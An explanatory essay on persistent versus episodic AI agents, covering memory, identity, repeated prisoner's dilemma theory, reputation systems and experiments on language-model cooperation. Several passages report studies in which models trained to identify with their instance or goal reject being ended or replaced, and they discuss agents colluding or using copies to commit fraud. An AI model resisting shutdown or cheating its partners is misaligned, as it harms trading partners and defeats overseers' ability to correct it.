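# Persistent and Episodic AI Agents: The Trade-off Between Cooperation and Self-Preservation

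## What it means for an AI agent to persist

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions of its own, such as sending messages, running code or placing orders. Some agents start afresh with every task. Others carry something over from the previous task, which changes how they deal with people and other programs.

Suppose two agents buy parts for a small manufacturer. One starts each day with no record of past deals, compares quotes and places an order. The other keeps a year's record of which suppliers delivered late, replaced a faulty batch without argument or gave a discount in a lean month. A supplier can cheat the first agent on Monday and again on Tuesday, but if it cheats the second, it may lose a year of orders. Suppliers keep records too, so the second agent also has a reputation to protect.

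An agent that expects to deal with others again has a reason to cooperate, because they can later reward or punish it for what it does now. It also has a reason to resist shutdown, since it would lose those dealings if someone switched it off.

An episode is one bounded run of an agent, such as a conversation, a task or a training trial. The forgetful buyer is an episodic agent, which starts each episode afresh and has goals that end with it. The buyer with the ledger is a persistent agent, which carries memory, a recognisable identity or goals from one episode to the next. Any one of these is enough to make an agent persistent, and it can have one without the others.

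### Four things that can last

An agent's memory is the record of earlier episodes that it can consult when it acts. Its recognisable identity is whatever lets others tell that they have dealt with it before, such as an account, a name or a signing key. Its horizon is how far into the future its goals extend. Operation means that the agent keeps running or that somebody restarts it.

Memory lets the buyer punish a bad supplier, and identity lets suppliers punish a bad buyer. *Synergy* (2026), a design for agents that meet on an open network, says that without identity "every interaction starts from zero". The punishment also has to be hard to escape. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of markets in which AI agents trade, considers an agent that can use its good reputation to commit one large fraud and then return under a new name. If the new name costs little, reputation alone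 may not keep the agent honest. None of this deters an agent whose horizon ends tonight, even if it has a full record of past dealings.

| Agent | Memory | Recognisable identity | Horizon | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with a year's ledger and one goal, to fill today's order cheaply | A year | Company account | Today | One run per order |
| Model that answers a single question about how to set up its successor | None | None that others can check | The successor's working life | One reply |
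| Trader that keeps its files but opens a new account after each fraud | Full | Dropped at will | Years | Continuous |
| Monitor that compares each incoming price with a fixed limit | None | None | The current price | Continuous |

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked language models to choose settings for their successors, using single messages with no earlier conversation. Models without extra training handed the successor over to the human operator in 96 per cent of responses. After Hao and Ho trained models to describe themselves as identical with their goal, the models chose to make the successor their own continuation in 44 per cent. So a model with no memory can state a preference about what happens after its retirement. However, a choice from a menu is weaker evidence than a goal the model acts on, and these models had no tools to act with.

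### Weights, instances, context and files

A language model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that the computer runs every token through the same weights, and that each token leaves behind two sets of vectors, an index of the available information and the information itself. When the model processes a later token, it matches a query against the index and retrieves the relevant information. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, predicting what follows token 101 uses 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions).

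A model can use earlier parts of a conversation only if they are in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so the next one starts from the same weights and an empty context. For this reason, *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) lists statelessness among the flaws that agents inherit from language models. The provider also runs many instances of the same weights at once, each with its own context and no access to the others.

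A language model on its own is therefore close to the forgetful buyer. To make it remember, developers leave its weights unchanged and add files. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) presents a simple system with two text files. SOUL.md holds the agent's personality, values and constraints, and MEMORY.md is a running log of its exchanges. The earliest version pastes both into the system prompt, the block of instructions that the model receives before the user's messages, which works until the log outgrows the context window. A later version searches the log and inserts only the entries relevant to the current question. Many agents handle overflow more crudely, by replacing older messages with a summary and losing whatever it leaves out. Menon describes how users experience this loss, when the agent asks about something they settled an hour ago.

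An agent's identity and memory sit in separate pieces of text, so it can lose one and keep the other. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reconstructs a case from February 2026 in which this happened to "Paul", a personal assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic check-ins, the user said hello on the chat service Discord. The agent replied that it had no way to message him there, and referred to Paul as someone else. The connecting software had supplied the text describing Paul when it opened the session, but left it out whenever it resumed one. In a test of the same fault, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 from one turn to the next, while the conversation history stayed whole.

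Fraile Navarro then repeated the situation many times. None of 20 sessions went wrong when the persona text was present at every turn, but 37 of 40 did when it was missing after the first turn. Restoring it repaired all ten sessions in which he tried this. The conversation history could partly preserve the identity. When the conversation just before the text disappeared contained many references to Paul, the agent kept speaking as Paul in all 20 sessions. But an agent could also seem normal to a supplier chatting with it without having recovered the identity. Of 18 agents that had returned to normal conversation after the fault, only one answered as Paul when the user asked who he was talking to, compared with all 17 in the control group.

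### Which thing is the agent?

It is hard to say what counts as one AI agent when many conversations run on the same set of weights. Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, raises a similar difficulty because its 47,000 or so trunks are genetically identical and grow from one root system. A forester may treat each trunk as a tree, since the others stand when one is felled, while a geneticist treats the whole grove as one organism. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide what counts as an individual in the case of language models.

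Beckmann and Butlin, who survey the debate, think the strongest established candidate for what persists as an AI agent is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. They consider the model itself a poor candidate because its weights do not change during a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different ones. The hardware is no better a candidate, since a provider may compute one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip serves several conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin also suggest that the agent may be defined more narrowly, as a stable persona within the virtual instance. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the thread of memory that runs through a conversation, which survives even when the provider switches to a different model halfway.

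None of these fits the buyer with the ledger, because its competitors use the same model and each of its conversations ends by evening. The ledger, the account and the software that uses them last the whole year. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) similarly defines the lasting agent as a triple (*I*, *M*, *B*): a record of its identity, its private memory including unfinished work, and its "body" of code, prompts and policies. On this definition, the language model is a replaceable part, like the server and the chat account. Zhao and Zhao's own agent kept its identity, memory and task records when its operators moved it to another machine and replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude.

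This preserves the agent's records but does not guarantee that it will behave the same way, since a new model may make quite different deals using the same ledger. Zhao and Zhao claim only that the records continue. They also point out that copying the files to two servers creates two agents with the same identifier. Their remedy is an authority record that lets only one copy act as the agent, which works as long as every copy complies with it.

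Recognising an agent's character is different from identifying the individual that has it. Regular users of Claude often feel that they can recognise it by its manner, and Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, suggests that a real and stable character may well lie behind this feeling. But another model or a human parodist can imitate Claude's manner. A supplier who wants to know whether a buyer is the one that cheated him in March therefore needs something harder to copy than style.

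Perrier and Bennett try to put numbers on sameness. They define an agent's identity as the set of its attributes that stay within a small distance ε of their earlier values at all the times under consideration, so the answer depends on the stretch of time one picks. They then propose five scores:

- Identifiability is the share of fresh starts from one prompt in which the agent gives matching accounts of who it is.
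- Continuity is the share of questions about earlier steps that it answers correctly. An agent that hears at step 1 that its ID is 2934 should still know it at step 4.
- Consistency measures whether it answers rewordings of a question alike.
- Persistence compares its accounts of itself and its plans from one session to the next.
- Recovery measures how far corrections bring it back after something has thrown it off.

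Paul's case shows why a single score would not be enough. With his history intact, he could have passed the continuity test and failed the identifiability test. However, all five tests are based on the agent's output, and an agent can describe itself the same way every time while pursuing different goals.

The choice of boundary around an AI agent determines whether rewards and punishments work at all. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna takes the blame for everything Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets her way, Anna will confess to Betty's misdeeds to keep Betty free. A penalty has to fall on whatever has the goals, whether that is one instance or ten thousand copies that share them. The same applies to shutdown. If all instances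 of a model share one goal, ending a single conversation does little to hinder it. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly to reduce the models' resistance to shutdown. Arbel and colleagues note that this can work only if the weights are the right thing to preserve.

In their main experiment, Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on short statements that identified "I" with the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. They excluded any statement that expressed a wish or a value. Each variant became more likely to reject a proposal to end what it had learned to call itself, by 8 percentage points for the goal and 52 for the instance. Resistance to other changes mostly fell. The variants that identified with their weights objected to deletion, but 74 per cent of their responses approved it when an identical copy would continue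 elsewhere. For the variants that identified with the running instance, the figure was 11 per cent. These results again come from hypothetical choices, with one training run per variant. Still, they count against discussing a language model's self-preservation as if it were settled what the model would be preserving.

### The game and its terms

The prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950, is the standard model of the cooperative half of the trade-off. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Here, the buyer cooperates by paying in full and defects by inventing a complaint to hold money back. The supplier cooperates by shipping sound parts and defects by shipping rejects. The first number in each cell is the buyer's payoff, and the second is the supplier's.

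| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The buyer gains by defecting whatever the supplier does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the supplier cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the supplier defects. The supplier faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. Taking turns defecting would also be worse than cooperating, since each would get 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5.

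In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the game repeats, a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains. How much these later rewards and punishments affect an agent's choice depends on two numbers. The first is the discount factor, δ, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a payoff by δ for each round it must wait, so an agent with δ near 1 is patient. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 counts as 2.7 if it comes next round and 2.43 if it comes the round after. At δ = 0.5, it counts as 1.5 and then 0.75. The second number is the continuation probability, the chance that the game goes on for another round. At 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), the classic paper on how reciprocity gets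 started, also assumes that players meet again only with some probability.

The discount factor δ and the continuation probability both reduce the weight an agent gives to future rounds. An agent with δ = 0.9 in a game with a continuation probability of 0.9 gives the next round a weight of 0.81. But δ is part of the agent's goals, while the continuation probability depends on its circumstances, which other people can change.

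Shutting down an agent means stopping it from operating, but for a persistent agent we also have to specify what stops. Ending the running process leaves the ledger on the disk, ready for a restart. If the agent has copies, *Artificial Id* (2026), a study of agents with lasting drives, notes that stopping one of them is no longer the same as stopping the whole. Suppose that shutdown is complete and permanent, and that the buyer and its supplier would otherwise have cooperated forever. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the buyer values that future at 30 points, 3 from the present round and 27 from later rounds, so it loses 27 points if it is shut down after this round. At δ = 0 it loses nothing, because it places no value on later rounds. The loss also shrinks if the buyer's goals are satisfied when a copy or successor collects the points in its place.

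## Why future dealings and reputation make cooperation pay

The patient buyer would lose 27 points if it were shut down. The supplier cannot shut it down, but it can take away 18 of those points by refusing ever to cooperate again, since the buyer would then earn 1 point in each later round instead of 3. Cheating gains the buyer only 2 extra points today, so it does better to pay in full. Game theorists use the term "shadow of the future" for this effect of expected later dealings on present choices.

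### When cheating stops paying

Suppose the supplier follows a rule known as grim trigger. It ships sound parts until either side defects once, and then ships rejects forever. The four payoffs have standard letters. T is the temptation to cheat a cooperator (5 points), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment of mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0).

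A buyer that always pays in full earns R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A buyer that cheats in the first round earns T at once. From then on the supplier defects, so the buyer's best reply is to defect too, and it earns P in every later round. That is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is stable if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

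δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For the buyer and supplier, this threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 1/2. At δ = 0.5, honesty and cheating are both worth 6 points. At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. At δ = 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the buyer cheats.

Delaying the fraud doesn't help the buyer, because it faces the same choice after every cooperative round. The supplier's threat is also credible, because once either side has defected, each expects the other to defect forever, and neither gains by cooperating with a permanent defector.

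Grim trigger is harsh because a single payment lost by the bank would end the relationship. Tit-for-tat is milder. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A buyer that cheats a tit-for-tat supplier once, and then accepts one bad shipment without complaint, gains 2 points in the first of those rounds and loses 3 in the next. Deterring this requires a δ of at least 2/3, so tit-for-tat works only on a more patient agent than grim trigger does.

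Both rules require very little memory. A supplier using grim trigger has to know only whether anyone has ever defected, and one using tit-for-tat has to know only what the buyer did last time. The buyer needs a planning horizon long enough to include the punishment.

### How much shutdown risk cooperation can bear

The weight of the next round is the agent's patience multiplied by the continuation probability, which a risk of shutdown lowers. Let β stand for the agent's patience alone and q for the chance that someone shuts it down after any given round. The grim-trigger condition still holds, with an effective discount factor of

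δ = β(1 − q).

An agent with β = 0.99 that faces a 5 per cent risk of shutdown after each round has an effective δ of about 0.94, far above the required 1/2. The table gives the highest risk per round at which grim trigger still deters the buyer from defecting. The last column covers a buyer that loses less when the relationship breaks down, because mutual defection gives it 2 points a round instead of 1. This smaller loss raises the required δ to 2/3.

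| Patience (β) | Highest shutdown risk if P = 1 | Highest shutdown risk if P = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 17% | Cooperation fails even without risk |

These are risks per round, and rounds can be short. If an agent trades every day and has a one-in-ten chance of shutdown in any month, its risk per round is only about 0.35 per cent. If the supplier is also an agent with the same independent risk, both must survive for the dealings to continue, and the effective δ falls to β(1 − q)². With β = 0.99, cooperation can still pay if each faces a risk of up to 29 per cent per round.

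So cooperation between patient agents can survive a modest risk of shutdown. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same however the agent behaves. If overseers are more likely to shut down an agent that cheats, the risk becomes a further punishment for cheating and makes cooperation easier to sustain.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is one of many arrangements that patient players can sustain. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it responds as well as it can. For the buyer this is 1 point, which it can always secure by defecting. Suppose some pattern of moves would give each of two players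 an average payoff above its minimax payoff. If both are patient enough, the endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium in which they earn those averages.

In the proof, both players keep to the agreed pattern until someone deviates. Each then limits the other's payoff as much as possible for a set number of rounds before they return to the pattern. Punishing can lower the punisher's own payoff, but players carry it out because they would otherwise face further punishment. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin need an extra condition that makes it possible to reward players who punished.

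The theorem covers unfair bargains as well as fair ones. Suppose the buyer invents a complaint about every fourth order and the supplier always ships sound parts. The buyer averages 3.5 points a round and the supplier 2.25. A patient supplier may put up with this if the alternative is a permanent breakdown, which would leave it with 1 point a round.

Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of the prisoner's dilemma, it is the only equilibrium when the discount factor δ is below 1/2, and cooperative equilibria appear alongside it once δ reaches 1/2. Two agents that expect to deal with each other for years may therefore cheat each other the whole time, each correctly expecting the other to cheat.

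In this theory, "cooperation" means conduct that benefits the players, and it can harm people outside the game. Suppose two suppliers quote prices to the same manufacturer every week. They cooperate by keeping their prices high and defect by undercutting each other. The shadow of the future helps them collude just as it helps a buyer and a supplier trust each other, and the manufacturer pays more as a result.

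### What a known last round does

None of this holds if both sides know which round will be the last. Suppose the buyer and the supplier both know their contract ends after 20 orders. On the 20th order, neither can punish the other later, so both defect. On the 19th, both know the other will defect on the 20th whatever happens on the 19th, so neither has future cooperation to lose and both defect again. The same argument applies to every earlier order, back to the first.

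An open-ended contract of the same expected length avoids this problem. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the operator will shut the buyer down after each order, the expected number of orders is still 20, but another order might always follow. Announcing an agent's retirement date can therefore harm cooperation more than a constant risk of shutdown does.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found this result disturbing because people in experiments usually cooperate for at least part of a game of known length. They explained this cooperation by a small doubt about the other player. If the supplier believes there is a small chance *p* that the buyer can only play tit-for-tat, a calculating buyer has a reason to imitate that type. As long as the buyer never cheats first, the supplier can't rule out that it is a tit-for-tat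 player. Once the buyer cheats first, both sides know that it is calculating, the argument from the last round applies, and they defect until the end.

Kreps and colleagues showed that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on *p* but not on the length of the game. For the payoffs used here, their formula implies that a calculating buyer is certain to return the supplier's cooperation when more than 2 + 6/*p* rounds remain. With *p* = 0.1, that is 62 rounds. In a contract of 1,000 orders, the best equilibria therefore contain no cheating in the first 937. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose, so there is probably no cheating for some time after that either.

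How much a doubt helps depends on what it is about. If the supplier suspects that the buyer enjoys mutual cooperation, but both know the supplier's own motives, defection throughout is still the only equilibrium. If each suspects this of the other, they can cooperate until near the end, but won't necessarily do so. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, with the right choice of suspected irrationality, a long game with a known end can produce any outcome that the folk theorem allows. The explanation is therefore more convincing where there is independent reason to think that some players follow tit-for-tat. Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted people's behaviour well.

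Doubt about which round is last can have the same effect. The original argument assumes that the length of the game is common knowledge, meaning both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a theoretical paper, shows that a very small departure from this assumption is enough to make cooperation possible.

### How people play

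*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared open-ended games with games of known length. In the experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played the prisoner's dilemma for money on computers. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, which it did with probability 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, everyone knew that the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, the expected lengths of the three random versions. No two students met in more than one game. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices from the fourth game onwards, when the students had had time to learn.

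| Expected number of rounds | Random end | Known end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |

In the fourth round, 35 per cent of choices were cooperative when the game might continue, and 11 per cent when everyone knew that round was the last. The students evidently anticipated this, because cooperation already differed in the first round, at 46 per cent in games that might continue and 35 per cent in games with a known end.

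Dal Bó also used two slightly different sets of payoffs. The grim-trigger condition requires a δ of at least about 0.54 under the first set and 0.45 under the second, so a continuation probability of 1/2 meets it only under the second. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds under the first set and in 19 per cent under the second. Strikingly, this small change in payoffs mattered where the theory predicts it should. Yet cooperation was far from general, both here and in the longest random games, where it reached 38 per cent.

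Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 such studies, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices, and found that the continuation probability affected cooperation much more once people had experience. They estimated that raising it from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase cooperation in the opening round of a typical game from 49 to 62 per cent among people playing for the first time, and from 20 to 81 per cent by their fifteenth game. The first experiments, in the 1970s and 1980s, found so little effect because each subject played only one repeated game under each set of conditions.

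The survey also tests economists' common assumption that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it. In the seventh game, 49 per cent of opening moves were cooperative where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14 per cent where it could not. The 49 per cent is an average over very different cases. In one set-up 86 per cent cooperated, while hardly anyone did in another, where a player who cooperated with a defector lost eight times what mutual cooperation gained. The grim-trigger condition doesn't reflect this loss because it doesn't include S.

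S matters because neither side can be sure that the other will start by cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore use a stricter test, called risk dominance. Cooperation passes if a player would still choose grim trigger when it thinks the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect. For the buyer and the supplier, this requires δ to be at least 0.6. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but failed this test, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. Cooperation became common only where it passed comfortably. The buyer should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the supplier plays grim trigger is more than 6 per cent at δ = 0.9, 20 per cent at δ = 0.75, or 50 per cent at δ = 0.6.

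This makes the figures for shutdown risk look too generous. A buyer with β = 0.99 and a 40 per cent risk of shutdown after each round has an effective δ of 0.594. That meets the grim-trigger condition but narrowly fails the risk-dominance test, so human players in the same position would probably defect. With a 5 per cent risk, δ is 0.94, and cooperation comfortably passes both tests.

Much of the behaviour fits the theory's account of why people cooperate. Permanent defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 set-ups for which researchers had estimated strategies, and hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally. People were also 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their previous partner, usually a different person, had opened the last one that way. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) put six language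 models through Dal Bó's experiment and also found more cooperation when the game might continue, but the models responded to changes in the situation less than people did.

Pricing experiments suggest that human sellers collude less than they could. Dal Bó describes a 1963 experiment in which Fouraker and Siegel didn't tell the sellers how many rounds there would be. There was some collusion in markets with two sellers and none in markets with three. In a later experiment with limited production capacity, prices settled above the competitive level but far below what a monopolist would charge.

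### Reputation among strangers

A buyer in a large market may never meet the same supplier twice, but it can still have a reason to behave well if the next supplier knows how it treated the last one. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps someone and a third party returns the favor.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) simulated a population of 100 players in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. In each randomly drawn pair, one player could give up 0.1 units of payoff to give the other 1 unit. Every player had a public score, which began at zero, rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when it refused. Each player also had a threshold, and helped only those whose score reached it. After 125 pairings, the players left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and the next generation began with scores of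 zero.

In the simulation, each player took part in only 2.5 pairings on average and almost never met the same partner again. Yet after 166 generations, the only remaining strategy was to help anyone whose score was not negative. The players did not plan ahead. Selection produced the cooperation that foresight produces in the repeated game, so an agent with a short horizon could still follow a rule that builds a reputation if its developers keep the versions that earn most over time.

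With occasional mutations, cooperation came and went in cycles. When everyone helps, players who help without checking scores do as well as those who check, so they can spread by chance. Once they are common, defectors can exploit them, until players who check scores drive the defectors out again.

The mechanism depends on how much of the population learns of each decision. When about ten randomly chosen players saw each decision, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of a population of 20, 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100. Using a simplified version of the model in which scores are either good or bad, Nowak and Sigmund showed that cooperation can be stable only if the probability that a donor knows the other player's score is greater than *c*/*b*, the cost of helping divided by its benefit. A player that refuses to help saves *c*, but loses *b*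 later if the next potential donor has heard about the refusal.

Players must also stay around long enough for their reputations to affect how others treat them. With *c*/*b* = 0.1, cooperation in the model requires an average of about 1.2 rounds per lifetime if everyone's score is public, and 3 if donors know only a fifth of the scores. Better knowledge of scores can thus make up for shorter lifetimes, though a player that will certainly act only once gains nothing from a good score.

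Judging an action often requires knowing who it affects. Suppose a supplier refuses to ship to a buyer with a string of unpaid invoices. An observer who sees only the refusal will think worse of the supplier, and other suppliers will learn not to punish cheats. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that theorists therefore concluded that scoring actions alone is unstable. Stable rules also consider the recipient's reputation, so that refusing to help a known cheat doesn't harm one's own. Adding more information than this increases cooperation only a little.

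Even a good rule is hard for a learning agent to discover, because the reward for a decent act comes late and depends on other agents' opinions. When Lin and colleagues placed learning agents in populations that judged by such rules, agents using several standard reinforcement-learning methods ended up treating everyone alike. Agents using a method that accounted for how each act changed others' judgements, and how those judgements then affected the agent, reached 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation.

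Records made by people can leave out bad transactions. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes an eBay seller who, after a mix-up, sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. The seller plainly cared about his reputation, and he protected it by paying to keep a bad transaction off his record. Users also hesitated to criticise each other because they feared criticism in return, and eBay's founder had to urge them to leave negative comments when they were deserved.

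### Why cheap names weaken reputation

Friedman and Resnick analysed a large group whose members meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma, with everyone's past moves public. Newcomers replace a fraction α of the players each round, so 1 − α acts as a discount factor. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who wrongly defected in the previous round, and nearly all play is cooperative. If new names are free, a player can cheat, re-register and be welcomed as a newcomer.

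One answer is for the whole group to stop cooperating forever after anyone defects. This works in theory, but a single accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone. A more robust answer is to let established players cheat newcomers some of the time, while newcomers have to cooperate with them. A cheat who starts again under a new name must go through this again, and if the treatment is bad enough, cheating isn't worth it.

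Honest newcomers suffer too. In Friedman and Resnick's model, the group achieves a share of 1 − α/(2 − α) of the gains from full cooperation, where α is the fraction of players who leave in each round. That is about 95 per cent if a tenth leave and about 89 per cent if a fifth leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does significantly better in large groups where players occasionally make mistakes. The loss grows with turnover, so it would be larger in a market full of short-lived agents.

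Charging for names avoids the bad treatment of newcomers, but a fee high enough to deter the rich may keep out the poor. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters a hundred times less to one group of players than to the rest. Any fee high enough to deter the first group is far more than the rest can afford.

Their preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person one certified pseudonym for each community and never a second. It need not learn which pseudonym belongs to whom:

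1. The player creates a new pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private, to serve as the pseudonym.
2. She disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, signs the request with the key that proves her real identity, and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that she has no earlier certificate for this community and signs the disguised key without seeing what it is.
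4. She removes the disguise, which leaves a validly signed pseudonym.

Players then cooperate with certified names and defect against all others. This gives everyone a reason to use a certified name, and cooperation is almost complete again. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, likewise argue that disposable identities do more harm than anonymity. Their scheme for giving each person one pseudonym relies on "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person.

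### Agents that operators can copy, rename or reset

A software agent can't appear in person, and it has no real name to sign with. It can also create thousands of key pairs in moments, so a key proves only that two messages come from a holder of the same key. To give agents identifiers they can't discard, somebody has to tie each identifier to a person or company that can't easily start over under a new identity. The intermediary in Friedman and Resnick's scheme could certify the operator without revealing the operator's identity to trading partners.

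The effect of reputation also depends on how many identifiers an operator gets. If each agent has its own identifier, the operator can use one agent to commit fraud, give up that agent's reputation, and keep running the others. If the operator has one identifier for each market, all its agents in that market share a record, and they all lose their good reputation if one cheats. The shared record is the stronger deterrent, provided that whoever decides how the agents behave cares about what happens to all of them. However, it also means that a careful operator's reputation can suffer because of its worst agent.

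Copying raises the gain from a fraud as well as the number of possible culprits. Suppose the buyer, with δ = 0.9, normally places one order per round, but for a single round ten copies of it trade at once under the same account. If all ten are honest, they earn 30 points in that round and the account earns 27 afterwards, for a total of 57. If all ten cheat, they earn 50 points, and the account still earns 9 afterwards even if every supplier punishes it forever, for a total of 59. The condition that kept one buyer honest no longer holds, although the buyer is as patient as before. Zhao and Zhao's authority record, which lets only one copy act for the agent, would prevent this, as would a cap on unsettled orders per identifier.

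An operator with several accounts can also fake a good record. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, the computer pairs the players, but in most markets traders choose their own partners. Two accounts with the same owner could therefore place orders with each other repeatedly and praise the service. A system that counts good deeds would raise both accounts' scores, even if no outsider had ever trusted either one. Identifiers tied to the operator would let others discount such praise.

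If a reset wipes the buyer's memory but keeps its account, the buyer can still protect itself against bad suppliers. It can consult a public record, as the players in Friedman and Resnick's model do, in place of its own memory.

The operator can also put a new model behind an old account. The record is then weak evidence of the new agent's skill or care, but it can still motivate good conduct if whoever controls the agent would lose by damaging the account. A company can be that controller even when its agents are short-lived. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Tadelis in which people can privately sell their names when they leave. A clean name sells for more, so even the last customer is worth treating well. Similarly, an operator that plans to hand the account to a successor has a reason to keep the old agent honest through its final order.

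## Whether language models cooperate because of the future

A buyer that cooperates strategically pays in full only while it expects its future orders to be worth more than the gain from cheating. A language model might make the same calculation, or it might pay in full because its training made cooperation its usual response. Cooperation that comes from habit or training is dispositional, and it continues when the agent has nothing left to gain by it.

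Strategic and dispositional cooperators behave the same way in most repeated games. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make the players expect fewer future rounds while keeping everything else the same. A strategic cooperator will then start to defect, while a dispositional one will keep cooperating.

A disposition can still be conditional. An agent that plays tit-for-tat out of habit punishes a cheat because it responds to its partner's last move, without considering how many rounds are left.

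### Shortening the future

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the same payoffs as the buyer and supplier (5, 3, 1 and 0). Six of them began with 24 agents, two copies each of a Gemini model from Google, a model from OpenAI and ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and strategies that scored above average then gained copies at the expense of the rest.

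Before each move, Payne and Alloui-Cros gave the language model the rules, the chance that the match would end after that round, and up to 20 earlier moves. They told the models to maximise their total score and to explain each choice before making it. The models made 31,949 decisions in total.

Two tournaments used older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash), and three used newer ones (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in these five tournaments.

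| Chance of ending after each round | Older Gemini | Newer Gemini | Older OpenAI | Newer OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 85 | 81 | 88 |
| 25% | 47 | 77 | 80 | 87 |
| 75% | – | 2 | – | 96 |

For an agent that cares only about its total score, these chances correspond to δ values of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Grim trigger needs a δ of at least 0.5, so cooperation can be an equilibrium in the first two rows but not in the last. The newer Gemini model behaved much as the theory predicts. In the shortest matches, it never cooperated after the first round, whatever its partner had done. By the end it had 16 of the 24 places, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting had the other eight.

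OpenAI's newer model instead cooperated more, and by the third phase of that tournament no copies of it were left. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play as a collapse into pure, unconditional cooperation, but its strategy may hardly have changed. At every match length, it almost always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation and seldom cooperated with a partner that had just exploited it (16 per cent of the time in the longest matches and one time in six in the shortest). When three-quarters of matches end after one round, a model that opens by cooperating can rarely retaliate, so its cooperation rate rises even if its strategy stays the same.

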